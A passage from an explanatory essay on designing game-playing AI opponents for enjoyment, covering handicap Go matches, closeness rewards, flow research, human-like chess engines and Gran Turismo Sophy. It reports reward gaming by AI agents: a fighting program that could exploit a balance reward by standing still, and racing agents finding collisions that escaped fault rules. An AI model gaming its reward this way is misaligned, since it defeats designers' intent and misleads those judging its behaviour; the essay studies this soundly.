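His retirement also had other causes. According to Futurism, he told Yonhap that his nationality kept him out of the Chinese and Japanese professional leagues, and he had already left the Korean one in a dispute over how it handled money. His older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, found AlphaGo's victory shocking but kept playing, and now trains with AI systems. The case is good evidence that an unbeatable program can take away one person's pleasure in a game, even in matches the program isn't playing, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

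### Players who want a stronger opponent

Many people seek out opponents who will probably beat them, and some philosophers think they have good reason to. According to Nguyen, Tom Hurka holds that games are valuable to play because they offer difficult achievements, so a harder game is better as long as humans can still succeed at it. Nguyen disagrees, because an easier game can offer other pleasures, such as a feeling of power. Even on Hurka's view, making a program stronger adds nothing to the game's value once nobody can ever beat it.

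A handicap can give the weaker player a chance to win again, as when an adult playing a child starts a game of draughts with only eight pieces. In chess, the stronger side may start without a knight or even a queen, and some chess engines play people online with these handicaps.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son) reports that he chose two stones because a human cannot win an even game and he thought three would give him the advantage. Some analysts had suggested that he might need as many as six, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5.

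The match was suspenseful despite his head start. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* likens the second game to a horror film, with KataGo pursuing him for nearly five hours as his lead shrank. The game was close without KataGo having to hold back.

The computer's estimates made the series look much duller than it was. They put Shin's chance of winning at about 99% when the third game began, which by the formula above leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the result. But International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that his estimated chance had also passed 99% in the first game, before he made a mistake in a corner and lost. These estimates depend on how a program would play on from the position, and a tired person protecting a lead may play quite differently.

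Shin had reasons to play besides pleasure. He received 150 million won (about $108,000) for appearing, another 50 million for each win, and a car. He had also said beforehand that narrowing the gap would be meaningful, a goal that requires a stronger opponent. Afterwards he said that his victory didn't compare with the one game Lee had won against AlphaGo on even terms. The handicap made winning possible, but it also seems to have made the win mean less to him. His one complaint about KataGo as an opponent was that it doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. That fits a program that, like minimax search, evaluates each move by assuming a strong reply.

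Other players value strong programs mainly as teachers. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, believes that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with three stones. Lee himself has become more positive about learning from AI. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, describes players around the world using AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. In The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026), he says that watching AlphaGo made him realise players had seen only a small part of a much larger world.

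Someone who asks KataGo for the best move in a finished game isn't playing against it. Suits called this "technical activity", the use of efficient means to reach an end that is valuable in its own right. Here the end is to understand the position, and a stronger program usually helps. The professional then uses what they have learned in games against other people. In March 2026, at the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo ten years before, Lee said that the human game could continue because every move contains a player's personality and emotions (The Korea Herald, *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*).

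## Rewarding an even contest, and whether even contests are more fun

Shin's two-stone head start gave him a close match against a program that was still trying to win. A designer can also write closeness into the reward function, and this is the commonest substitute for rewarding fun itself. If $x$ is the final score difference, the simplest version is

$$R_{\text{close}}(x) = -|x|$$

which is highest, at 0, for a draw and drops by 1 for every point by which either side wins. If the game has no score, the designer can use the player's chance of winning, $p$:

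$$R_{\text{even}}(p) = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

This reward is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, falls to 0.5 when the player wins a quarter or three quarters of the time, and is 0 when the result is certain. A single game doesn't reveal $p$, so the program has to estimate it from a run of games or from the position on the board, as KataGo does.

Neither reward is zero-sum, which is a problem for self-play. If two copies of a program both earn $-|x|$, they can maximize their reward by helping each other to a draw. A program trained this way would get no practice at keeping a game close against someone who wants to win. The program needs a practice opponent with a different reward, or it has to learn to win first and hold back afterwards.

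### Flow and the inverted U

The usual argument for rewarding close contests comes from flow theory. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the idea in 1975, after interviewing people about absorbing activities such as chess and rock climbing. In the version that game designers use, people enjoy a task most when its difficulty matches their skill. They get bored if it is too easy and frustrated if it is too hard, so a graph of enjoyment against difficulty looks like an upside-down U.

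The theory is vague about where enjoyment peaks. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, point out that Csikszentmihalyi and a co-author placed it near "a 50/50 balance" without explaining what that meant. It could mean how often the player succeeds or the odds as the player sees them. $R_{\text{close}}$ and $R_{\text{even}}$ define the balance differently, so a program can do well on one and badly on the other.

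Later versions of flow theory also require high skill and high difficulty, which would exclude two beginners who are equally bad at draughts. *Investigating the “Flow” Experience*, a critical review, argues that researchers should distinguish flow from the conditions that supposedly produce it. An AI rewarded for close games is rewarded for creating one of those conditions, whether or not the player is absorbed.

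Commercial games were changing their difficulty during play to suit the player's performance, a technique known as dynamic difficulty adjustment, long before anyone settled these questions. *Resident Evil 4*, a horror game from 2005, continually grades the player's performance from 1 to 10 and uses the grade to set how enemies attack and how much damage they do. On the normal setting, the player starts at grade 4 and can drop to 2 or climb to 7. Most players did not know the system existed.

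### Learning to win, then picking a worse move

In *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection* (2005), Andrade, Ramalho and colleagues considered rewarding a fighting-game program directly for keeping the fight even. They decided against it, partly because the program would be useless against an expert until it had learned. They also foresaw that it could earn the reward without giving the player a good fight, by hitting the player hard and then standing still with its guard down until the player had evened the scores.

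Their alternative separates learning to fight from deciding how well to fight. They built it for Knock'Em, a game in which two fighters start with 100 life points each and punch, kick and throw fireballs for up to 90 seconds. It works as follows:

1. The program learns to win. It earns the life it takes from its opponent minus the life it loses, and builds a table that estimates the long-run reward of every action in every situation. A situation records things like how far apart the fighters are and whether either has the energy for a fireball.
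2. In each situation, the program ranks its thirteen possible actions by those estimates. A program at level 1 always takes the best action, and one at level 6, where it begins, takes the sixth best.
3. About ten times a fight, the program compares the two fighters' remaining life. If the player has more, the fight is too easy. If the program leads by less than 10 points, the difficulty is about right, and if it leads by more, the fight is too hard.
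4. The program then moves one level towards its best action if the fight is too easy, or one level away from it if the fight is too hard.

The middle band in step 3 slightly favours the program because Andrade and colleagues wanted it to play a little better than the player. The paper's worked example reverses the two directions in step 4, which contradicts its general description of the method.

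Developers call deliberate errors of this kind "artificial stupidity". The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who remarked in 1950 that a machine posing as a person would have to get some of its sums wrong. Plausible errors are hard to produce. A program could weaken itself by sometimes acting at random, but Andrade and colleagues note that a fighter looks absurd if it leaps backwards when nobody is attacking or punches at an opponent far out of reach. They expected lower-ranked actions to look more sensible than random ones. But a rank doesn't show how much worse an action is. In draughts, the second-best move may be as good as the best one, or it may lose the game immediately.

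Andrade and colleagues tested the method only on simulated opponents, with 30 fights against each. A program that always took its best action beat a scripted fighter by 52 life points on average and a randomly acting one by 55. The adaptive program finished an average of 0.4 points ahead of the scripted fighter, 4.5 ahead of the random one and 7.3 behind a fully trained learner. The standard deviations of these margins were between 20 and 24 points, so many fights were not close even though the averages were near zero. At the time, the researchers were running an experiment with around 100 people to find out which opponent was actually entertaining, and they called the first results encouraging.

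Noblega, Paes and Clua (2019), in *Towards Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Game Balancing*, went back to putting balance in the reward, but used a neural network instead of the table. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting*, a more recent study of players' flow, uses a side-scrolling brawler, in which the player fights one group of enemies after another. The enemies choose from a fixed set of behaviours, and the adaptive version changes the priority of each behaviour based on how earlier encounters went. In the comparison version, the enemies don't adapt.

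That design can show whether players prefer one set of enemies to the other. It is less suited to showing that they prefer an even fight, because adaptive enemies may also be more varied or less predictable. Cutting and colleagues complain that some earlier research assumed games were balanced because they used difficulty adjustment.

### Making the level fair

A program can make a contest more even by changing the map instead of weakening the opponent. Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert (2023), in *Balancing of competitive two-player Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to edit maps for a survival game. Two players search a six-by-six grid of tiles for food and water. Forest tiles provide food, and stone and water block the way. A player wins by collecting five pieces of food first or by outliving the other.

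One program generates a playable map, and the balancing agent then improves it by swapping pairs of tiles. After each swap, two copies of the same scripted player play the map 14 times. The agent calculates $b$, the share of the wins that went to player 2, counting a draw as a win for both. A $b$ of 0 means that player 1 won every game, 1 means that player 2 did, and 0.5 means that they won equally often. The paper gives the reward for a swap at step $t$ as

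$$r_t = b_{t-1} - b_t + \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a bonus for reaching exactly 0.5 and is otherwise zero.

As printed, the formula works only for maps that favour player 2. A swap that takes $b$ from 0.9 to 0.6 earns 0.3, but one that takes it from 0.1 to 0.4, an equally good improvement, earns −0.3. Rupp and colleagues describe the reward as positive whenever the balance improves, so they presumably meant the distance from 0.5:

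$$r_t = |b_{t-1} - 0.5| - |b_t - 0.5| + \alpha$$

Over a series of swaps the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent earns half of the increase in $R_{\text{even}}$ from the first map to the last, plus any bonus.

Rupp and colleagues tested the trained agents on 1,000 maps. Of the maps that started unbalanced, the best version of the agent balanced 48.1% and improved 64.1%, using about five swaps per map. An older method, which replaced tiles instead of swapping them, balanced 30.4% and left many maps unplayable. On one map where the same player had won every game, a single swap put a stone in the path to some of the forest, and the two players then won equally often.

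Some of the successes may be partly due to luck, because the agent stops editing as soon as it measures an even split. If one player's true win rate is 60% and there are no draws, 14 games will still split seven to seven about 16% of the time.

The maps are also fair only for players of equal skill, because the simulation pitted two copies of the same artificial player against each other. Rupp and colleagues suggest simulating players of different strengths so that the map makes up for the gap, for example when an adult plays a child. No people played the maps in the published tests, so it is unknown whether people enjoy them more.

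### Opponents that are even only on average

Suppose four programs each play the child a long series of draughts games, and $x$ is the difference in pieces left at the end.

- The steady program is exactly as good as the child, and their games end two pieces apart.
- The erratic program crushes the child by ten pieces in half the games and collapses by ten in the rest.
- The generous program always builds up a big lead, then gives pieces away until the game is a toss-up that ends two pieces apart.
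- The stronger program always does its best and wins 70% of the games, by two pieces when it wins and with the same margin when it loses.

| Program | Child's chance of winning | $R_{\text{even}}$ | Average $R_{\text{close}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 1 | −10 |
| Generous | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Stronger | 0.3 | 0.6 | −2 |

The erratic program earns the maximum $R_{\text{even}}$, although the child never has a close game with it. The result is as uncertain as a coin toss before each game but obvious after a few moves. The information measure from the Elo calculation has the same defect, because it also depends only on $p$.

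$R_{\text{close}}$ penalizes the erratic program but not the generous one, because it depends only on the final score. The fighter that stands still and waits to be hit exploits this too. A designer could instead measure how uncertain the outcome is after every move. Formulas for suspense start from this measure, but the generous program could learn to keep it high by giving its pieces away sooner.

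Racing games have a well-known version of the generous program, which developers call rubber-banding. The computer's cars speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead. This produces close finishes, but a player who notices it has little reason to drive well in the early laps. The designers Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams describe a game that based the difficulty of each level on the player's results in the previous few. Players worked this out and deliberately did badly before the hard levels.

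Knowing that a game adjusts its difficulty may not always spoil the fun for players. Cutting and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether the adjustment works better when players don't know about it.

### What players reported, and how long they stayed

Much of the evidence in favour of close games comes from chess. In *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) surveyed online players after each game. According to Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study*, 121 adults took part over two weeks, 14 withdrew, and the correlation between how challenging a game felt and how much players enjoyed it was 0.68.

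The study also compared enjoyment with measures that didn't depend on the players' impressions. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) summarises the study as finding that players enjoyed themselves most against opponents rated somewhat higher than themselves, but not much higher. Players also preferred close games, in which the two sides had taken pieces of similar total value, regardless of who won. The second finding supports something like $R_{\text{close}}$, but the first counts against $R_{\text{even}}$. Against an opponent rated 100 Elo points higher, a player's expected score is 0.36, so $R_{\text{even}}$ is only 0.72.

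However, nobody assigned these players to close or one-sided games. A close game may be more fun because both people played well, and someone who has just enjoyed a game may remember it as more challenging.

Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, therefore ran an experiment that controlled how close the scores stayed in a competitive video game. According to Trebuchet's *Winning Is Boring*, 72 undergraduates each played four rounds. They enjoyed narrow wins more than easy ones, and when they could choose an opponent to play again, 69% of their choices were opponents they had only just beaten, as WellBeing reports. *Enjoying the possibility of defeat* also found that people chose games they had rated as suspenseful over games that made them feel more competent. Cutting and colleagues are sceptical of the follow-up to the chess study because an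 experimenter manipulated the score by hand, which was imprecise and could have let the experimenter's expectations affect the results.

Lomas and colleagues got a quite different result with *Battleship Numberline*, an educational game for schoolchildren. A player told that a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, for example, clicks where 20 should be. A bigger submarine is easier to hit. The researchers randomly assigned 10,478 sessions to different target sizes, and to clicking or typing the answer, then recorded how long players kept playing.

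| Target size | Successful shots | Average number of shots | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29% | 12.6 | 61 seconds |
| Medium | 43% | 14.6 | 67 seconds |
| Large | 63% | 17.0 | 72 seconds |

Players played longer when the game was easier, with no sign of a peak at medium difficulty. Even the large targets were fairly hard to hit, so the peak might have been at an easier level than any tested. Lomas and colleagues ran a second experiment on about 70,000 players with much bigger targets and more generous time limits, and in almost all cases players still played the easier versions longer. They also learned more slowly from those versions.

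This is strong evidence about playing time, but the researchers didn't ask the children whether they were having fun. Most played during school hours, when the alternative may have been schoolwork. Activision's matchmaking test in Call of Duty has a similar limitation, since it tracked quitting and return visits rather than enjoyment. The children's game also had no opponent and no final win or loss, so a child who kept missing submarines didn't have the suspense of a close match to make up for it.

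### An opponent that aims for a chosen score

Cutting and colleagues came closest to testing a closeness reward directly. They made a board game, *Explorers vs Owls*, in which two players move three pieces each around a grid of hexagonal tiles. A player collects the coins on each tile they land on, and the tile they leave turns to lava, so the board gradually disappears. The game ends when nobody can move, and the player with more coins wins. A game takes two or three minutes.

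The computer opponent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays out many possible continuations before each move and favours the moves that led to the best rewards. An ordinary version of such a program rewards a win. This one earned the most when the final margin was close to a target, so its reward was roughly

$$R_m(x) = -|x - m|$$

where $x$ is now the player's score minus the program's, and $m$ is the target. With $m = 0$ this is $R_{\text{close}}$. The researchers recruited people online and assigned them to an easy game ($m = 15$), a balanced one ($m = 0$) or a hard one ($m = -15$). A typical player scored about 30 coins in pilot tests, so 15 was a big margin.

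The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Each of the 311 people in the final sample played two full games, answered seven questions about enjoyment, and then learned that they had earned their payment and could stop or play again.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median margin for the player | +18 | −1 | −15 |
| Player won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
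| Drawn | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

The program hit its targets well, but neither enjoyment nor the choice to play again differed significantly between the groups. The balanced group's enjoyment fell between that of the easy and hard groups, so there was no sign of an upside-down U. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the balanced group scored 0.2 points below the average of the other two, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.1 to +1.7. Since the standard deviation was about 8 points, balance could still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, at least for this game.

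Members of the balanced group lost 63% of their games, usually by very little, so the games were balanced in score but not in wins and losses. If a draw counts as half a win, their $p$ was about 0.25, and a program that did almost as well as possible on $R_{\text{close}}$ would have earned only about 0.5 on $R_{\text{even}}$. The experiment therefore tested narrow defeats more than it tested a fifty-fifty chance of winning.

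The researchers also found a small correlation between winning and playing again, which they interpreted as broadly consistent with the idea that easier games keep people playing. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with their table, which shows that everyone in the easy group won but that group was the least likely to play again.

A second preregistered experiment gave people longer to react to the difficulty. Deterding and Cutting (2023), in *Objective difficulty-skill balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*, had 309 people play five matches of a similar game against a program that tried to win, draw or lose. Players perceived the draw-seeking program as the most balanced. But balance had no effect on how they behaved, and their ratings of the experience didn't consistently show the upside-down U.

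### Why the findings conflict

Some of the earlier evidence in favour of balance probably came from weak measurement. Cutting and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies, all of which measured difficulty, skill and the balance between them by asking participants. Few people would call a game "too hard" and also say it was just what they wanted, so the answers are bound to agree to some extent. Even so, the meta-analysis found only a small relation between balance and motivation.

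That doesn't refute the 2015 experiment, whose design may explain much of the difference in results. The undergraduates played several rounds and could compare an easy win with a narrow one, while each person in *Explorers vs Owls* met only one kind of opponent. Someone who has won twice by 18 coins may be content if they have never had a close game to compare those wins with. If so, evenness could matter to someone who plays the same program every week but make no difference in a seven-minute test.

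People's reasons for playing differed too. The chess players had chosen chess, and many presumably cared about their ratings, while Cutting and colleagues paid their participants. In the second part of their 2012 study, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi analysed reports that 1,109 young people made during their daily lives. They found that challenge was more strongly associated with enjoyment in activities people did for their own sake. However, about a quarter of the people who played *Explorers vs Owls* kept playing after they had earned their money.

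The game was also new to them, and novelty may have made all three versions enjoyable. In a puzzle or a racing game, part of the pleasure may come from getting better, and an opponent that adjusts to every improvement hides that progress. In the balanced group, the median change in margin from the first game to the last was zero, so a player who was learning would not have seen it in the score. Cutting and colleagues raise this possibility. They found no link between improvement and enjoyment, but their program had left very little improvement to measure.

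Larger collections of ratings do show a preference for intermediate difficulty. *Leveling up fun* analysed nearly 1.8 million votes on levels from a puzzle game, a racing game and a platform game, and found this preference in all three. People also liked levels that were about as hard as they had expected, and achievement mattered to them. The levels were mostly obstacles for one person to overcome, so the result doesn't show that people want to win half their matches against an opponent.

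Whether players choose the difficulty also seems to matter. *Is difficulty overrated?* randomly assigned some players of an online educational game to a difficulty level and let others pick their own. As Cutting and colleagues describe the result, players who had no choice played longer the easier the game was, and the upside-down U appeared only among those who had deliberately chosen a level. Choosing a hard level may make failure easier to accept, or the people who choose one may like hard games.

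The evidence gives little reason to fix the reward's target at a draw or at $p = 0.5$ for every player. Cutting and colleagues' program can aim for other margins just as easily, but the designer must still find the right $m$ for each player. One way is to ask players to choose the difficulty before the game starts, as a child does when deciding that the adult should begin with nine pieces.

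## Rewarding the way the opponent plays: human-likeness, style and sportsmanship

An opponent can match a player's strength exactly and still be strange or unpleasant to play against. Suppose a chess engine usually makes the best move but occasionally makes a random legal one. With the right share of random moves, it will win half its games against a club player and earn the maximum $R_{\text{even}}$. But a chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, most of them bad, so the engine will sometimes leave its queen where a pawn can take it. Two moves later it may find a grandmaster-level combination, and people don't play that inconsistently.

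Human mistakes have more of a pattern than a weakened chess engine's. Beginners often miss a fork, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, but when they lose a piece they usually see that they can take back. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob et al., 2024) quotes a player rated 1139 on the chess site Lichess, who said that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, made bizarre and even catastrophic moves when weakened to suit the player. A novice might miss an obvious fork, the player wrote, but would at least try to save the queen.

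Chess sites more often weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, say that the sites began doing so because stronger engines had become less fun and less instructive to play. To test whether this makes an engine play more like a person, they gave positions from real Lichess games to 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit. The engines chose the human's move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version, even the weakest, matched strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. The best version for predicting a beginner's moves is the strongest one, although it plays far better than the beginner does.

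### Copying players of a chosen strength

Maia, the program that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built with their colleagues, learns from human games instead of self-play. Its neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. If $m_i$ is the move that a person with rating $k$ played in position $s_i$, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(m_i \mid s_i, k)$$

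This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the formula doesn't depend on who wins. A move that loses the queen counts as correct if the person played it.

The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. They tested each version on 10,000 new games from every band. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's most probable move is the one the person played.

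Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players close to the level it had learned from, with peak accuracies of about 51% to 53%. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reached 46% at best, and each version predicted players of every level about equally well. When the researchers let Maia look ahead before choosing, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

An accuracy of 53% may be better than it sounds, because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. A program that has to name a single move therefore can't always be right, and nobody knows the highest accuracy it could reach.

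Later programs have come a little closer. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine networks with one that covers all levels, and tests whether its predictions change sensibly as the rating rises. Allie, built by Zhang and colleagues, takes all the moves of the game so far as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3 and compares all four programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess.

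| Program | Year | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, scored higher than Maia-2 on the same test, at 53.7%, although as far as Zhang and colleagues know, nobody had trained it specifically for chess.

A person's next move depends on more than the position on the board. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) gives a small network the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. The moves raised its accuracy at predicting the next move by about 5 percentage points, and the clock raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2%. Otter's result comes from slower games, so it can't be used to rank Otter against Maia-3. Other researchers are trying to imitate individuals or particular kinds of player. According to *Matilda* (2026), Maia4All can adapt to one player after about 20 of their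 games, and KataGo has a network that imitates Go players of a chosen strength and era. A developer could use such methods to build an opponent that plays like a particular friend.

### How a good prediction can be a poor imitation

Move-matching accuracy is a flawed target because it can reward a program for playing better than the people it imitates. Suppose 100 players of the same strength face the same position. Sixty find the good move, twenty make one mistake and twenty make a different one. A program that always plays the most popular move will match 60% of the players, the highest score possible. It never makes a mistake in this position, whereas the players make one 40% of the time. If this happens throughout the game, the program will be much stronger than anyone it learned from.

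The program can instead choose moves at random, playing the good move 60% of the time and each mistake 20% of the time. It then errs as often as the players do but matches their moves only $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 44\%$ of the time, so the more human-like opponent gets the lower score.

The basic version of Allie chooses this way. It can occasionally pick a move that hardly anyone would play. One opponent, rated 2038, complained of a lost piece that "seemed to come out of nowhere". It was also too weak for experts. Against players rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136.

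To fix this without making Allie play like an ordinary engine, Zhang and colleagues based the amount of search on its prediction of how long a person would think. If Allie predicts that a person would spend $t$ seconds on a position, it examines $\lfloor c\,t \rfloor$ possible continuations, where $c$ is a constant. It therefore searches further ahead where people would stop to think, and hardly at all where they would reply at once. Allie also pauses for about as long as it predicts a person would, and it can resign. On recorded games, its predicted thinking times correlated at 0.70 with the real ones. It would have resigned in 86% of the positions where people did and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

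The researchers put Allie and Maia on Lichess, where the programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They grouped the opponents by rating and measured how far each program's performance was from the average rating in each group. The gap averaged 49 Elo points for the version of Allie that varies its search and 146 for Maia. The extra search did not reduce Allie's accuracy in matching human moves, which was 55.9%.

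These results all concern how the programs play, but Zhang and colleagues also asked people about the experience of playing against them. After a game against Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that it played like a human, compared with 24.8% for Maia, and 38.6% strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play against, compared with 27.5% for Maia.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a more human-like opponent can be more fun, but it has weaknesses. The gap in enjoyment is much wider than the gap in perceived humanness, so people may have liked something else about Allie, such as its timing or how well it matched their strength. The players were volunteers who chose to answer. The invitation on Lichess may also have shaped their expectations, because it said that Allie predicts human moves better than Maia and asked for help in improving it.

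Everyone knew that both opponents were programs, so nobody preferred Allie because they took it for a person. But knowing this could still limit how much human-like play adds to players' enjoyment. In eleven of the twenty studies that Ito reviewed, the researchers misled people about their opponent, and in ten of those a computer was always playing. These studies can show how much players care whether they are told the opponent is a person or a program, but not whether more human-like play would make up for knowing it is a program.

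### Gran Turismo Sophy and the price of a collision

Maia and Allie could learn human habits from millions of recorded games. Sony AI had no comparable record of sportsmanship when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo, so it had to express sportsmanship through the reward function. Racing drivers may defend their position firmly, but they may not barge another car off the road. Human referees called stewards watch replays to decide who was to blame for a collision, and no precise rule captures their decisions.

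Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several failures. The first reward function penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and the agent became timid. It braked when other cars passed and gave way when they approached, which a clever opponent could have exploited. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained another agent with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to go by, and then drove round alone.

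The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The game could report that two cars had touched, but not whose fault it was. The researchers didn't have enough judged collisions to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, drawing on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, but each time the agent found a way to hit other cars without being penalised, as OpenAI's boat had scored without finishing the race.

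Just over a week before a public event in July 2021, the agents raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The drivers warned that stewards at the event would disqualify the agents.

The team spent the remaining week training new agents, mainly with a different set of collision penalties. With each square bracket equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, the part of the reward for collisions was roughly

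$$-c_1[\text{any contact}] - c_2(\Delta v)^2[\text{agent rear-ends a car}] - c_3[\text{unsporting contact}]$$

The first penalty, $c_1$, was small. The second grew with the square of $\Delta v$, the difference in speed between the two cars. The third applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe and covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight or hitting one mid-turn. A bad collision could incur all three.

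An invented example shows why small and large penalties can work together when neither works alone. Suppose the agent is stuck behind another car and has four choices:

- Wait, which gains nothing.
- Try a fair pass, which gains 5 but has a 30% chance of contact that isn't the agent's fault.
- Give the other car a sly shove that the fault rules miss, which gains 6.
- Ram it off the road, which gains 18 but breaks the fault rules.

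| Penalty | Wait | Fair pass | Sly shove | Ram | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for any contact | 0 | 4.4 | 4 | 16 | Ram |
| 20 for any contact | 0 | −1 | −14 | −2 | Wait |
| 20 for breaking the fault rules | 0 | 5 | 6 | −2 | Sly shove |
| 2 for any contact, plus 20 for breaking the fault rules | 0 | 4.4 | 4 | −4 | Fair pass |

No single penalty for all contact would produce fair passing here. The penalty would have to be above 18.6 to make ramming less rewarding than a fair pass, but above 16.7 waiting is already more rewarding than a fair pass. The fault rules deal with the ramming, and the small penalty also applies to contacts they miss.

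These penalties discourage bad driving but don't rule it out. If the sly shove gained 7 instead of 6, it would be worth 5 after the small penalty, and the agent would go back to shoving. The right weights therefore depend on how much a place in the race is worth. Besides changing the reward, Sony AI tested the new agents and picked the best ones for the event.

A penalty for any contact had made the early agents timid. Sony AI gives two reasons why it no longer did. One is that the agents had become better at driving near other cars. If the risk of contact in the fair pass falls from 30% to 10%, the pass is worth 3 even with a penalty of 20, so the agent will try it. Larger neural networks, better training and better information about other cars all helped. An early version sensed other cars with imaginary beams that measured distance but not speed, so the agent couldn't tell directly whether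 the car ahead was braking. The final version received a list of the nearby cars ahead and another of those behind.

The other reason is the choice of training opponents. In a later comparison, the researchers trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them in teams of four against the October 2021 version of Sophy. Agents that had practised only against the game's built-in drivers got middling scores and caused many collisions, because they had met too little variety. Agents that had practised against aggressive drivers learned that being close to another car usually ended in a crash, so they kept their distance and weren't very competitive. Agents that had practised against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents got the best team scores and caused the fewest unsporting collisions, but the researchers had to choose this mixture by hand.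 A reward for good manners may therefore produce very different behaviour depending on whom the agent practises with.

At the July event, stewards recorded two collision infractions and one warning against the agents, and one infraction against the human drivers. With only three races, these counts are too small to show that either side drove more cleanly, but neither side came close to disqualification. The humans won 86 points to 70. At a rematch in October, after more work on the agents, Sophy won 104 to 52.

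Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the program's commercial release after these events. Players of Gran Turismo 7 could race against it on four circuits in February 2023. It became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. By March 2025 it could drive well over 500 cars, and since then players have been able to add it to races they design themselves and choose its car and tuning. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 as part of a $29.99 expansion.

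Sony AI says that it trained later versions for more "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", and describes racing against Sophy as fun and exciting. But it supports these descriptions with quotations from its own staff and gives no ratings from players. There is good evidence that the reward changed the agent's driving, especially since the agent failed in such different ways before the change. This doesn't show whether people enjoy racing the polite version more. They probably do, at least if they would otherwise be forced off the track, though some may like a rival who plays a little dirty.

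Sony AI is also looking for easier ways to adjust how Sophy drives. In its 2026 account, it describes a method, led by researchers at Berkeley, that can adjust a fully trained Sophy, for instance to drive more conservatively, with as few as 100 laps of corrective data, compared with 80,000 for an older method. In another project, a language model writes the reward function from an instruction such as to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions. The designer doesn't have to write the formula, but someone still has to know what kind of driving to ask for.

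### Fighters with different styles

Every racing agent should meet the same standard of sportsmanship, but the designer of a fighting game may want many opponents with different styles. The adaptive program for Knock'Em changed only how well it fought. In *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a collection of agents for *Street Fighter II*, a 1990s arcade fighting game.

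They based their work on assumptions about what players like, taken from industry research and their own experience as players. They assumed that people prefer opponents of similar strength, but also want variety and opponents who know advanced techniques. An important technique in *Street Fighter II* is the special move, which the player performs by pressing a sequence of buttons with exact timing.

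The agents' reward is a sum of parts, and the designer sets the weight $\lambda$ of each:

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{health}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{special}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{distance}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{air}} + \dots - \text{costs}$$

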